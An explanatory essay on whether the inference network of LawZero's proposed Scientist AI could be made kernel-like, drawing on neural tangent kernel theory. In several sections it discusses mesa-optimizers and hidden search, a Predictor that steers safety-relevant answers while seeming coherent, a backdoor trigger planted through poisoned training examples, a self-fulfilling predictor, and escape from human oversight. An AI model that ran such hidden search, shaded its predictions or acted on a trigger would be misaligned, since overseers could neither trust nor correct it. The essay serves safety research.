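# Would a kernel-like inference network be capable enough for Scientist AI?

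## Why would anyone want Scientist AI's inference network to be kernel-like?

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would estimate how probable statements about the world are, and explain those estimates, without pursuing goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the research at LawZero, a nonprofit where he is scientific director. The proposal responds to a worry about how today's most capable AI systems are trained. Developers first train a neural network, a very large adjustable function, to imitate human writing, and then reward it for outputs that people approve of. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that both steps can instil goals that no developer chose, such as self-preservation. A system that only predicts might avoid this and still help researchers or serve as a check on other AI systems.

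However, Scientist AI would itself rely on a large neural network, and it is not obvious from a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) how it reaches its answers. The network might learn to search and plan internally even if nobody intended it to. A kernel-like network would answer each question only by comparing it with training examples, using a kernel, which is a fixed function that scores how similar two inputs are. This would seem to leave no room for planning, but such a network might also be too weak to do science.

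### What the Predictor computes

The Predictor, the central part of the design, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it takes "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. Language models also work with probabilities, but they predict which word comes next in a text. To separate truth from wording, the developers would sort the training data into factual observations, such as measurements and proved theorems, and communication acts, which record that somebody said something. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat would enter the data as a true record that somebody made the claim, and the Predictor would still have to estimate the probability that the claim itself is true.

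The 0.05 should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior and the data by the rules of probability. The calculation starts from a set of theories that might explain the data. Each theory has a prior weight, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, choose a prior that favours short theories: every extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. The next step multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood, which is how probable the observed data would be if the theory were true:

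P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The longer theory draws level only if it makes the data 1,024 times more probable than its rival does. A prediction is then the average of what all the theories predict, weighted by these posterior probabilities:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Averaging over theories matters for safety. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the average still assigns a probability of one half to harm, while a system that had settled on a single theory might miss the risk entirely.

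Nobody can carry out this sum for realistic questions. It is fairly easy to estimate how probable wet grass is if it is raining, but estimating how probable rain is if the grass is wet means considering snow, sleet, a sprinkler left on, and every combination of causes that the question does not mention. Statisticians have methods that sample these possibilities afresh for each question, but they can be slow and inaccurate. Amortized inference instead does most of the computation once, during training, and produces a neural network that gives approximate answers directly. It is called amortized because the computation done in training is spread over many questions. *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* attributes the gain in speed, which can reach many orders of magnitude, to the structure that similar problems share.

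Developers can train such an inference network without knowing the right answers in advance. They can use a score that reaches zero only when the network's probabilities match the posterior, and compute it from priors and likelihoods without completing the full sum. More computation should therefore bring the network closer to the posterior, though any finite amount leaves some error. Developers also cannot tell from the score what kind of computation inside the network produces its answers.

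### From inference machine to Predictor

The design has gone through several versions. Bengio's early blog post *AI Scientists* described one network that generates theories and another that learns from it how to answer questions. He called the second network the "AI Agent" because a user could ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the reply. He thought the theory generator was safer.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues kept this division under new names. A world model generates theories, and an inference machine turns them into probabilities for particular questions. They explain the split with the game of Go. The rules fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network because the consequences of the rules are much more complicated than the rules themselves. Likewise, the equations of physics are short, but calculating the properties of a large molecule from them takes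 a great deal of computation. The system would need real data mainly to identify the theories. The world model could then generate synthetic examples to train the inference machine, as many as computing power allows.

The 2026 version has a Predictor, an Explainer and a scaffold. The Predictor takes over the role of the inference machine, and the inference network is its neural core. The Explainer is a learned component that proposes hypotheses relevant to a question. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose a proof sketch, and the Predictor would estimate the probability of each step. The system can answer in a single pass through the inference network or average over several sets of hypotheses from the Explainer. The scaffold is ordinary, inspectable code that calls the Predictor and acts on the result. It can use the Predictor as a guardrail, blocking outputs whose estimated risk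 of harm is too high. LawZero describes a user who asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

Several features of the design aim to keep goals out of the Predictor. It learns from a fixed dataset, and no part of the training signal depends on what happens in the world after it gives an answer. It keeps no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues would not start it from an existing language model, though they see value in experiments that do. Any planning the system needs belongs in the scaffold, where people can audit it. These measures govern what goes into the inference network and what happens to its answers, but they don't constrain the computation in between, which is whatever training produces.

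### Search inside a trained network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of what might go wrong there. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. The definition concerns how a system works internally, not how it behaves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Training a network is itself a search through possible settings of its parameters. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because its search is one level below the training process. Hidden search is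 a plainer name for the process inside such a network that generates options and selects among them by some criterion.

The danger is that the network may learn a different criterion from the intended one. Training selects a network for its outputs on the training data, so it cannot distinguish between two criteria that agree on those data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and the difference would show only in a maze where the doors are another color. In 2019 this was mostly speculation about future systems. Researchers have since begun to look for internal planning in real networks. In *38.3*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, Filan (2024) interviewed Erik Jenner about his work on look-ahead inside networks that play chess.

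Some hidden search would be harmless, and even welcome, in a predictor. In the wet grass example, a network might generate hypotheses about the cause, score each by how well it fits the evidence, and report a probability for rain. A different network might treat its possible answers as actions, score each by what people would do after reading it, and report the one with the highest score. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, calls learned inference of the first kind "mesa-induction" to distinguish it from mesa-optimization. Demski was discussing language models, which pick up patterns within a single prompt, and argued that even signs of planning ahead in them could be purely epistemic, meaning concerned only with what to believe.

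The distinction is sound, but it is hard to apply to a network from outside. "Accuracy" can refer to either kind of criterion. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the match to make the prediction come true. A system that maximized its long-run accuracy could likewise gain by making the world more predictable. Scientist AI's training doesn't reward this, which removes the most obvious cause of such behavior but not every possible cause. Hubinger and colleagues point out that predicting people involves reasoning about how they choose between options, and that a network with machinery for this could apply it to its own outputs. Demski also grants that good reasoning involves agency in principle, especially when time is short.

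Bengio and colleagues (2026) are still concerned that the Predictor's weights could contain an optimizer that gives coherent explanations in general while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue probabilistically that such Predictors are rare and that training doesn't particularly favor them, but this leaves hidden search possible. If someone could show that a network contained no search at all, they wouldn't need to work out what kind of search it contained.

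### Compression or similarity?

One reason to expect hidden search is that an inference network has a limited number of parameters. It must handle far more questions than it could store answers to, and a general procedure usually takes less room than a list of its results. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze, where the list of turns that leads through it can be longer than a program that solves any maze. A training process biased towards compact solutions might therefore arrive at the program even if it only ever saw one maze. In their toy model, training can supply P bits of optimization, there are N kinds of task that each need a different policy, and it takes f(x) bits to build a network capable of x bits of search on its own. Each task then benefits from (P − f(x))/N + x bits, because training has to spread its effort over all N tasks while the network's own search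 goes entirely into the task at hand. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best x is where one more bit of internal search requires N more bits of training, so more varied tasks favour more search. Bayesian inference looks like a strong candidate for this kind of search, since the theories are short, the possible questions are endless, and generating explanations and weighing them is a compact way to get from the theories to answers.

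This argument shows that search would be useful, but not that training will produce it. The toy model assumes that the tasks have nothing in common, whereas questions about rain in Montreal and rain in Toronto have a lot in common. Search also takes many steps of computation, and Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to make it less likely and memory to make it more likely. A Predictor that answers in one pass and keeps no memory between queries has little time to search.

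The opposing view is that a trained network may contain no such procedure because it interpolates. On this view, the network's answer to a new question is close to a weighted sum over its training examples, with the most similar examples counting most. If the measure of similarity was fixed before training, then training only set the weights, and nothing in the sum proposes options or picks among them. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores a separate answer for every input, which according to Hubinger and colleagues can never be a mesa-optimizer. They do not discuss kernel-like networks, but such a network resembles a lookup table that also fills in the gaps between its entries. *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (Beren, 2022) draws a related distinction between direct optimization, which computes the best response afresh in each new situation, and amortized optimization,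 which learns a mapping from inputs to solutions, in the wording of Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a later version of the same post. However, the label "amortized" is not enough to support the kernel view, because it describes how developers obtained a network, and that network could still run a search each time it answers. Being kernel-like is a claim about the network's computation, and people would have to establish it for each particular network.

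Applying this idea to Scientist AI is an extrapolation, since Bengio's group does not ask for a kernel-like network. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wanted the inference machine to be as large as their resources allowed, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues argued that the Predictor could use the same architectures as ordinary language models. A kernel-like core is attractive because it would address their remaining concern at its source, but it could also make the network much less capable. Many scientific questions are worth asking because nothing on record closely resembles them, and LawZero holds that accurate prediction cannot come from memorizing facts and has to draw on general principles such as Newton's f = ma. A kernel-like network has only its examples and a measure of similarity that someone chose before training. Synthetic examples from a world model could fill some of the gaps, but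 only if the measure places the right examples close to the question.

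## What makes a trained network kernel-like?

Kernel regression is the simplest method that answers by similarity alone. It takes a set of training examples, each an input xᵢ with a known answer yᵢ, and predicts with a weighted sum of similarities:

f(x) = w₁k(x, x₁) + … + wₙk(x, xₙ)

The weights are the numbers that make the sum reproduce the known answers. Suppose there are two examples, with answer 1 at x = 0 and answer 0 at x = 1, and the kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). This equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The two examples have a similarity of exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.607, so the weights have to satisfy

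w₁ + 0.607w₂ = 1 and 0.607w₁ + w₂ = 0

which gives w₁ ≈ 1.58 and w₂ ≈ −0.96. The second weight is negative because the first example alone would push the prediction at x = 1 up to 0.96, where the answer should be 0. The midpoint x = 0.5 has a similarity of exp(−1/8) ≈ 0.88 to both examples, so the prediction there is 0.88 × (1.58 − 0.96) ≈ 0.55.

The prediction also depends on the kernel. With a much narrower kernel, x = 0.5 would resemble neither example, and the prediction would be close to 0.

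For larger datasets, the prediction for a new input x is K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y, where K(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and each training input, K(X, X) is the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, and y is the list of known answers.

### The tangent kernel

Nobody chooses a kernel when designing an ordinary neural network, but under some conditions training turns out to be kernel regression anyway. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with parameters θ, and let θ₀ be its random starting parameters. If the parameters change only a little, the output changes roughly in proportion:

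f(x; θ) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f₀ is the untrained network, and the gradient ∇f₀(x) lists how strongly the output at x responds to each parameter. This approximation, called the network's linearization, is a straight-line function of the parameters but can be a complicated function of x.

Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the parameters in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. To raise the output at a training input x′, it moves them along the gradient at x′. This also raises the output at x to the extent that the gradients at x and x′ point the same way. The tangent kernel measures that overlap with an inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results:

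K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Two inputs are similar in this sense if adjusting the network's answer to one also shifts its answer to the other. For squared error and very small steps, and leaving out the constant that sets the speed of training, the output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

If K stays fixed and K(X, X) has an inverse, the errors on the training examples shrink exponentially to zero. Adding up the changes along the way gives the trained network:

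f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

This is the untrained network plus a kernel regression on its errors. The untrained part is random, but developers can remove it, for example by subtracting the initial output. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that the linearization also holds for other measures of error. The result is still a weighted sum over the examples, though the weights generally have no such simple formula. With a frozen kernel, therefore, "nothing happening inside the network during training affects the evolution", as the lecture notes *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put it.

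A kernel-like network is not necessarily Bayesian. Lee and colleagues found that if training adjusts only the last layer of an infinitely wide network, the average prediction matches an exact Bayesian posterior. If training adjusts every layer, the predictions generally don't correspond to the posterior of any probabilistic model. Their work was not about Scientist AI, but it also means that lazy training alone would not make the Predictor's probabilities Bayesian. That would still have to come from the score that the developers train it on.

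### Width, output scale and parametrization

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gives the main result on when the kernel stays fixed. It considers fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. It proves that as the number of units per layer (the width) grows without limit, the tangent kernel approaches a definite formula and stays there throughout training. The formula depends on the depth, the type of unit and the spread of the starting parameters, but not on the answers in the training data. Roughly speaking, the kernel stays fixed because, when there are very many units, each has to change very little.

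Training in which the parameters move this little is called lazy. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) objects to the word because whole hidden layers still change in very wide networks, even though single units hardly do. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that the units' collective change is significant. However, the kernel still stays fixed in the infinite-width limit even as the layers change, and that is the restriction that matters here.

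Besides width, *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists several other conditions for the theorem: special scaling factors in the network, infinitely small training steps, unlimited training time, and parameters that stay near their starting values. Real networks can only approximate these conditions. Lee and colleagues proved that, if the steps are small enough, a network of width n stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearization. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, and the relative change in the kernel shrank nearly in proportion to 1/n.

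Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that width is not the underlying cause. They show that almost any model with adjustable parameters becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and the developer multiplies it by a large factor α. The parameters then have to move only about 1/α as far to fit the same answers, and over such a short distance the linearization is accurate. For squared error, they give this condition for lazy training:

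(initial error) × (curvature) / (slope)² ≪ 1

The slope is the size of the first derivative of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, and the curvature is the size of the second. Multiplying the outputs by α multiplies both by α, so the left side falls as 1/α.

Wide networks often train lazily because of how developers usually scale their outputs. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, developers can multiply the sum of the units' outputs by 1/√m or by 1/m. Chizat and colleagues show that training gets lazier as m grows with the factor 1/√m, but that the units' weights still change substantially at any width with 1/m. They also tested large image-classification networks with an α of ten million. 100% of the units were active for the same inputs before and after training, but the networks classified images much worse than ordinary ones.

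*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) gives a general classification of such choices. A parametrization sets how the multipliers, the starting parameters and the learning rate (the size of the training steps) depend on width. The paper proves that as width goes to infinity, a network under any parametrization in a broad family either breaks down, learns nothing, learns features, or follows a fixed kernel, and that it cannot both learn features and follow a fixed kernel. The standard parametrization leads to the kernel limit, while an alternative called the maximal update parametrization, or μP, leads to feature learning.

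An experiment with Word2Vec, an early method that represents words as lists of numbers learned from text, illustrates the difference. In the kernel limit, the lists for American cities and states were essentially random even after training. Networks that learned features separated the cities from the states, and wider networks separated them more clearly.

Yang and Hu stress that their result concerns the infinite-width limit, and that a standard network of finite width can still learn features. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter and are commonly used for language models. With these optimizers, a nonlinear version of the kernel regime replaces the original, so the weighted sum derived above no longer describes training exactly, even if the features stay fixed.

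### Fixed kernels, learned kernels and path kernels

Researchers also use the language of kernels for networks whose tangent kernel changes a great deal. A single formula shows why this is possible and what it leaves out. For any network trained by gradient descent in very small steps,

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ(t)K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

where K_t is the tangent kernel at time t and eᵢ(t) is the error signal from example i, which for squared error is yᵢ minus the network's current answer. If the kernel never changes, it comes out of the integral. Each example then has a single weight, wᵢ = ∫ eᵢ(t) dt, which is the same for every question. A new question can affect the learned part of the answer only through its similarity to the examples.

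*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) showed how to rewrite the formula when the kernel changes. The path kernel adds up the tangent kernel throughout training, so it measures how similarly the network's answers to two inputs responded to the parameters during that time. The trained network is then a sum of path kernels, each multiplied by an average of the error signal from one training example. Domingos concluded that deep networks essentially memorize their training data and compare new inputs with it, and that this "casts doubt" on the common view that they discover new representations.

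Domingos's proof doesn't establish that every network is already kernel-like, which would leave little to ask for in Scientist AI. The weights in his sum depend on the question, as he acknowledges in a remark after the proof. Each example's weight is an average that gives more weight to the moments in training when that example was similar to the question, so another question gets different weights. A sum of this form excludes almost nothing. Even with one training example x₁, you can write any function f as a(x)K(x, x₁), wherever the similarity isn't zero, by setting a(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁).

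Domingos's theorem adds information by showing how training determines each training example's weight in the kernel sum. But it applies to any differentiable model trained by gradient descent, including one that had learned to search. Domingos also gives a version in which every weight is −1, but this only moves the error signals into the kernel, which then depends on the examples' answers as well as their inputs. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends the theorem to learning rates that vary during training. This makes the theorem more general, so it doesn't further restrict what a network can compute.

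Kernels can also describe a network after training. *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) calls the tangent kernel computed after training the "after kernel". According to Lin's *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), replacing the initial kernel with the after kernel sometimes allows the formula for lazy training to approximate a network outside the lazy regime. Researchers do not yet understand in general when this works.

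Where it does work, the network's answers really are close to a weighted sum of similarities. However, the similarity measure might contain everything the network has learned. Suppose the kernel is K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′), where f is the finished network. Kernel regression on a single example x₁ then gives

K(x, x₁)K(x₁, x₁)⁻¹f(x₁) = f(x)f(x₁)f(x₁)/f(x₁)² = f(x)

as long as f(x₁) is not zero. The description is exact, but anyone who wants to evaluate the kernel first has to run the network, including any search inside it. The example is less contrived than it looks. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the best kernel for learning a function efficiently has exactly this product form. They trained a network with four hidden layers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and its tangent kernel came closer and closer to a version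 of that ideal kernel for ten classes.

Of these ways of describing a network with a kernel, only a kernel fixed before training limits what the network can learn, because the data then cannot change which cases count as similar. "Before training" has to mean before any training, including pretraining. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel of a sufficiently wide pretrained network remains stable during fine-tuning, including for networks of the kind used for language models. Fine-tuning can therefore be lazy, but it uses a kernel that was formed during pretraining, when the network was free to learn features.

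### How far real networks leave the lazy regime

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the tangent kernel while they trained image classifiers for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. They compared the kernel's tables of similarities at different times, using a distance that is zero when one table is a multiple of the other. The kernel changed rapidly in the first two or three epochs, then kept changing more slowly. The same pattern appeared when they held the learning rate constant, so the training schedule's reduction of the learning rate does not fully explain the slowdown.

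To measure how much these changes mattered, they trained a network normally up to some epoch and then switched to its linearization, which freezes the kernel at that point. A kernel frozen after three or four epochs led to at most a third as many errors as the initial kernel, and one frozen after 30 to 90 epochs did about as well as full training. Even very low learning rates did not bring ordinary training into line with the theory, because a gap remained between the network and its linearization in the first few epochs.

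Other researchers have studied the direction in which the kernel changes. One measure is kernel-target alignment, a score that is high when the kernel rates examples with the same answer as similar. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) reports that this score rose during training in a small classifier of handwritten digits and in two larger networks that classify photographs. The exact values deserve some caution, because *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) found that alignment can seem to dip rather than grow just before the network starts to improve, depending on how one measures the size of the kernel. It also found that direct comparisons between the kernels of different networks are very noisy.

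In a small experiment by Lin, a network's tangent kernel changed when the network learned a general rule. The network was trained to add two numbers modulo 29, which is like adding hours on a 29-hour clock. Its accuracy on new sums jumped from 0% to 100% at around epoch 90, some time after it had fitted all its training examples. Lin examined the strongest patterns in the kernel, which are the directions in its table of similarities with the largest eigenvalues. One group of 56 was present before training and matched the waves that the network uses to represent the two numbers. A second group of 56 appeared only at the jump and matched waves in the numbers' sum and difference. The initial kernel was therefore partly suited to the task, but it lacked the patterns that combine the two numbers.

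There is less direct evidence for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the tangent kernel of a vision transformer on ten training examples for 800 epochs. The kernel moved sharply towards its final form in the first 50 epochs and looked almost unchanged from about epoch 219. The paper presents this as evidence of stability, which is fair only for the later part of training, because the large early change means the kernel was learned. Ten examples are also too few to show whether the kernel settled across the whole dataset.

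Theoretical work on transformers also shows where the fixed-kernel description stops applying. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives how a transformer's error should fall with more computation, and its results are tight for nearly lazy training. They do not cover μP, or training long enough for the parameters to move far. In those cases, according to the paper, the kernel may align with the target or the network may shift abruptly into feature learning.

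Depth can make transformers lazy as well. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running representation of the input. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study the effect of multiplying each block's output by L^(−α), where L is the number of layers and α is now an exponent between 0.5 and 1. During training, the ratio of the nonlinear part of a block's change to the linear part scales as L^(α−1). With α = 0.5, this ratio halves whenever the depth quadruples, so in very deep networks each block behaves like its own linearization. With α = 1, the ratio does not shrink as depth increases. They confirmed this in a toy model but did not measure the tangent kernels of their language models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that represent words. Laziness in their sense is also a weaker condition than having a fixed kernel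 for the whole network, since it concerns how individual layers respond to particular groups of parameters. They recommend α = 1, which also made training more efficient than μP.

If these results extend to Scientist AI, a Predictor with an ordinary language-model architecture and ordinary training would probably not be kernel-like. To make it kernel-like, its developers would have to choose a large output scale or a suitable parametrization, and probably avoid adaptive optimizers. They would then need to check that the kernel had stayed fixed during training, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. The full tangent kernel has an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of outputs, and each entry is a sum over all the parameters. Canatar and Pehlevan used only 200 units per layer because of this computational demand.

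## Would a kernel-like network be free of hidden search?

### Why lazy training would not build a planner

If developers trained the Predictor in the lazy regime with squared error, its answer to a question x would be the untrained network's output f₀(x) plus a kernel regression on that network's errors, using a tangent kernel K that the data cannot change. The known answers enter only linearly, so if all of those errors doubled, the learned part of each answer would double too. Training therefore sets how much each example counts, but not how the network computes a question's similarity to the examples.

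The hidden units hardly change either, as the LessWrong forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* explains. In a network with N units per layer, the starting weights are typically about 1/√N in size, and each hidden unit affects the output through weights of that size. A training step that changes the output by about 1 therefore changes each hidden unit by only about 1/√N, or 0.001 with a million units per layer. The output can still change a lot because it sums many tiny changes. But a unit that detects cars after training must have detected them before training, and an untrained unit is extremely unlikely to compute such a complex function.

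A planner is more complex than a car detector because it needs parts that generate options, parts that predict what each option leads to, and parts that compare the results, all connected in the right order. Training cannot assemble these parts if the hidden units barely change during training.

This is only a plausibility argument. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* asks whether someone could prove that a network is very unlikely to learn a bounded tree search, but leaves the question for future work. The obstacle is that kernel theory describes what a network tends to learn as a mixture of basic patterns (mostly sine waves in the post's example), and nobody knows how to express "this network is deceptive" in those terms.

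In the comments on the LessWrong post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that useful features might be spread over many units, so that each unit changes very little but some combination of them changes a lot. The post's author agreed that such combinations exist. One example weights each unit by its effect on the output, but that combination mostly mirrors the change in the output, and the kernel stays fixed regardless. Finite width is a bigger gap in the argument. According to the author, how close a network comes to having a fixed kernel depends on its ratio of depth to width, so a deep Predictor would have to be extremely wide.

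### What the starting network might already contain

The argument only limits what training adds. If the developers start from a pretrained language model that already plans, f₀(x) includes the planner's output, and the gradients that define K also pass through the planner. Lazy fine-tuning would preserve the planner because it barely changes the hidden units. Subtracting f₀ from the output would not remove the planner's influence, because the similarities given by K would still depend on it. A kernel-like Predictor would need to start from random weights, or at least from a network that contains no search.

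The question of whether a random network could contain a planner by chance resembles a debate about the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks that could learn the task about as well on their own. A stronger version holds that some subnetwork can already do the task and that training finds it. In *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, Wentworth doubts that today's networks start out with circuits that recognize dogs. The number of possible circuits grows faster than exponentially with their size, so even a huge network can contain only a tiny fraction of them. He suggests that the real "tickets" are the functions a network can reach through small, linear changes to its parameters. In the lazy regime, training picks one of these functions.

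Some commenters cited experiments in which researchers deleted connections from a random network without adjusting the remaining weights. One such network reached 65% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. Wentworth replied that deleting connections changes what the remaining units compute, so it is a kind of training. This reply works well for a kernel-like network, because lazy training could not make such large changes.

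In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski drew a more worrying conclusion from the lottery ticket hypothesis. Suppose an attacker adds training examples that teach the network to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. If training only selects from what a random network already contains, the misbehaving version must be there from the start. It also fits all the ordinary examples, so ordinary training doesn't select against it. Demski at first took this as a sign that the hypothesis was wrong, but then became less sure.

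For lazy training, the kernel formula suggests a more reassuring answer, although Demski does not discuss this case. The parameters may well be able to reach the attacker's misbehaving version, which fits the ordinary data as well as the well-behaved version does. But gradient descent moves the parameters only along the gradients at the examples it sees, and with squared error it ends at the solution fitting those examples that is closest to the starting point. To reach the attacker's version, the parameters would also have to move along the gradients at the trigger examples, and training on the ordinary data does not move them in any direction that only the trigger examples supply.

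### Copying planners without planning

A network can give a planner's answers without containing a planner. Suppose the data record whether drivers took a bridge or another road to an airport, and each driver had checked the traffic and compared the routes. If the drivers at 8:00 and 8:10 took the bridge, a kernel predictor gives the bridge a high probability for 8:05. It doesn't need a map or a comparison of routes, because the data already contain the results of the drivers' planning.

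Demski argues that this kind of competence can be as dangerous as search. He uses "mesa-controller" for any learned strategy that effectively steers towards an objective, whether it searches or has memorized what works. He considers equally effective systems equally concerning. He also doubts that anyone can clearly separate search from other methods. He describes a range that starts with brute-force search, followed by Newton's method, which still iterates over possible solutions, then calculus, which finds them directly, then decision trees, and finally a lookup table.

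If a bridge closed last night, drivers would change their route, but a kernel predictor trained on their past routes would keep recommending the bridge until it got new examples. A harmful strategy it had copied would fail in the same way once people took steps against it. Demski notes that a system without an explicit objective has little reason to misbehave consistently in one direction. A kernel-like network might therefore repeat a manipulative sentence but be unable to carry out a manipulative campaign, unless its data contained many similar campaigns.

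Copying creates a different problem for Scientist AI. The Predictor has to distinguish "the procedure is safe" from "somebody wrote that the procedure is safe". Bengio and colleagues use the same words for both and mark the difference with syntax. They expect the network to learn what the syntax means by explaining a lot of varied data. A kernel fixed before training might rate the two sentences as almost identical because they share most of their words. Many recorded claims that the procedure is safe would then raise the Predictor's probability that it is safe. This imitation would have no goal behind it, but the design is supposed to prevent it too.

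### Regression inside a forward pass

"Kernel-like" can also describe what a network does after training. Transformers can learn a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. In some cases they do this with a similarity-weighted sum.

To see how, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave transformers prompts containing pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that followed a hidden linear rule, and then a new x whose y they had to predict. The paper shows that a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the prompt, can carry out one step of gradient descent on these pairs. The layer is simplified: it leaves out the softmax, which normally turns the layer's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Starting from a rule that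 always predicts zero, one step with step size η on N pairs leads to the prediction

(η/N) × [y₁(x₁ · x) + … + y_N(x_N · x)]

The layer's prediction is a weighted sum over the examples, with the inner product as the kernel. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, the prediction at x = 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which fits the rule y = 2x. For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same layer with the same parameters predicts 0.2 × (3 × 3 + 6 × 6) = 9, which fits y = 3x.

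Training alone produced this solution. Von Oswald's team trained a layer on prompts with ten pairs and ten-dimensional inputs, drawing a new random rule for every prompt. The trained layer performed identically to one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the hand-derived ones, apart from rescalings that don't affect the output. Transformers with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the error. The team calls these networks mesa-optimizers.

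*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to next-token prediction, suggesting that the transformer builds a small model of each sequence as it reads and improves that model as more text arrives. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that the trained transformer performs a single step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that it does not generally perform plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and his coauthors expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

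The connection to kernels is closer when the softmax is put back. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) shows that an attention layer can then carry out a step of gradient descent with a bell-shaped kernel like the one in the earlier two-example calculation, and with a step size that depends on where the new input lies relative to the examples. More generally, as *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) notes, standard attention is a kernel smoother, which averages the values at different positions and gives the most similar ones the most weight. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) constructs a transformer that computes such an average over the examples in its prompt:

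prediction = Σⱼ yⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/h²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/h²)

Here h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The construction shows that a transformer can do this, but not that training would lead to it.

These results make it harder to use "kernel-like" as a safety criterion. A network can run a kernel-like algorithm even if its training was not lazy, so finding such an algorithm in the Predictor would not show that training had left its features unchanged. A stack of kernel smoothers also need not be a kernel smoother, because each attention layer compares inputs through learned maps and later layers operate on the outputs of earlier ones.

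The same computation can count as both kernel regression and optimization. Von Oswald's team calls the single layer above an optimizer because it reduces an explicit error, but it does so with a fixed weighted sum, without listing any options. Its criterion is also harmless, since it only concerns how well a rule fits the examples in the prompt. To judge whether a Predictor is safe, people would need to know what it selects among and by what criterion, and they can't learn either from the word "kernel".

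### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, whatever computation it performs internally. They do not try to show that the Predictor contains no search. The developers first specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then compare the probability p of H when the system releases every answer that passes its guardrail with its probability when the system never answers. A Predictor is dangerous if releasing those answers raises the log-odds of H, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a chosen threshold. The exact Bayesian posterior supplies both probabilities, so underestimating its own risk does not make a Predictor count as safe.

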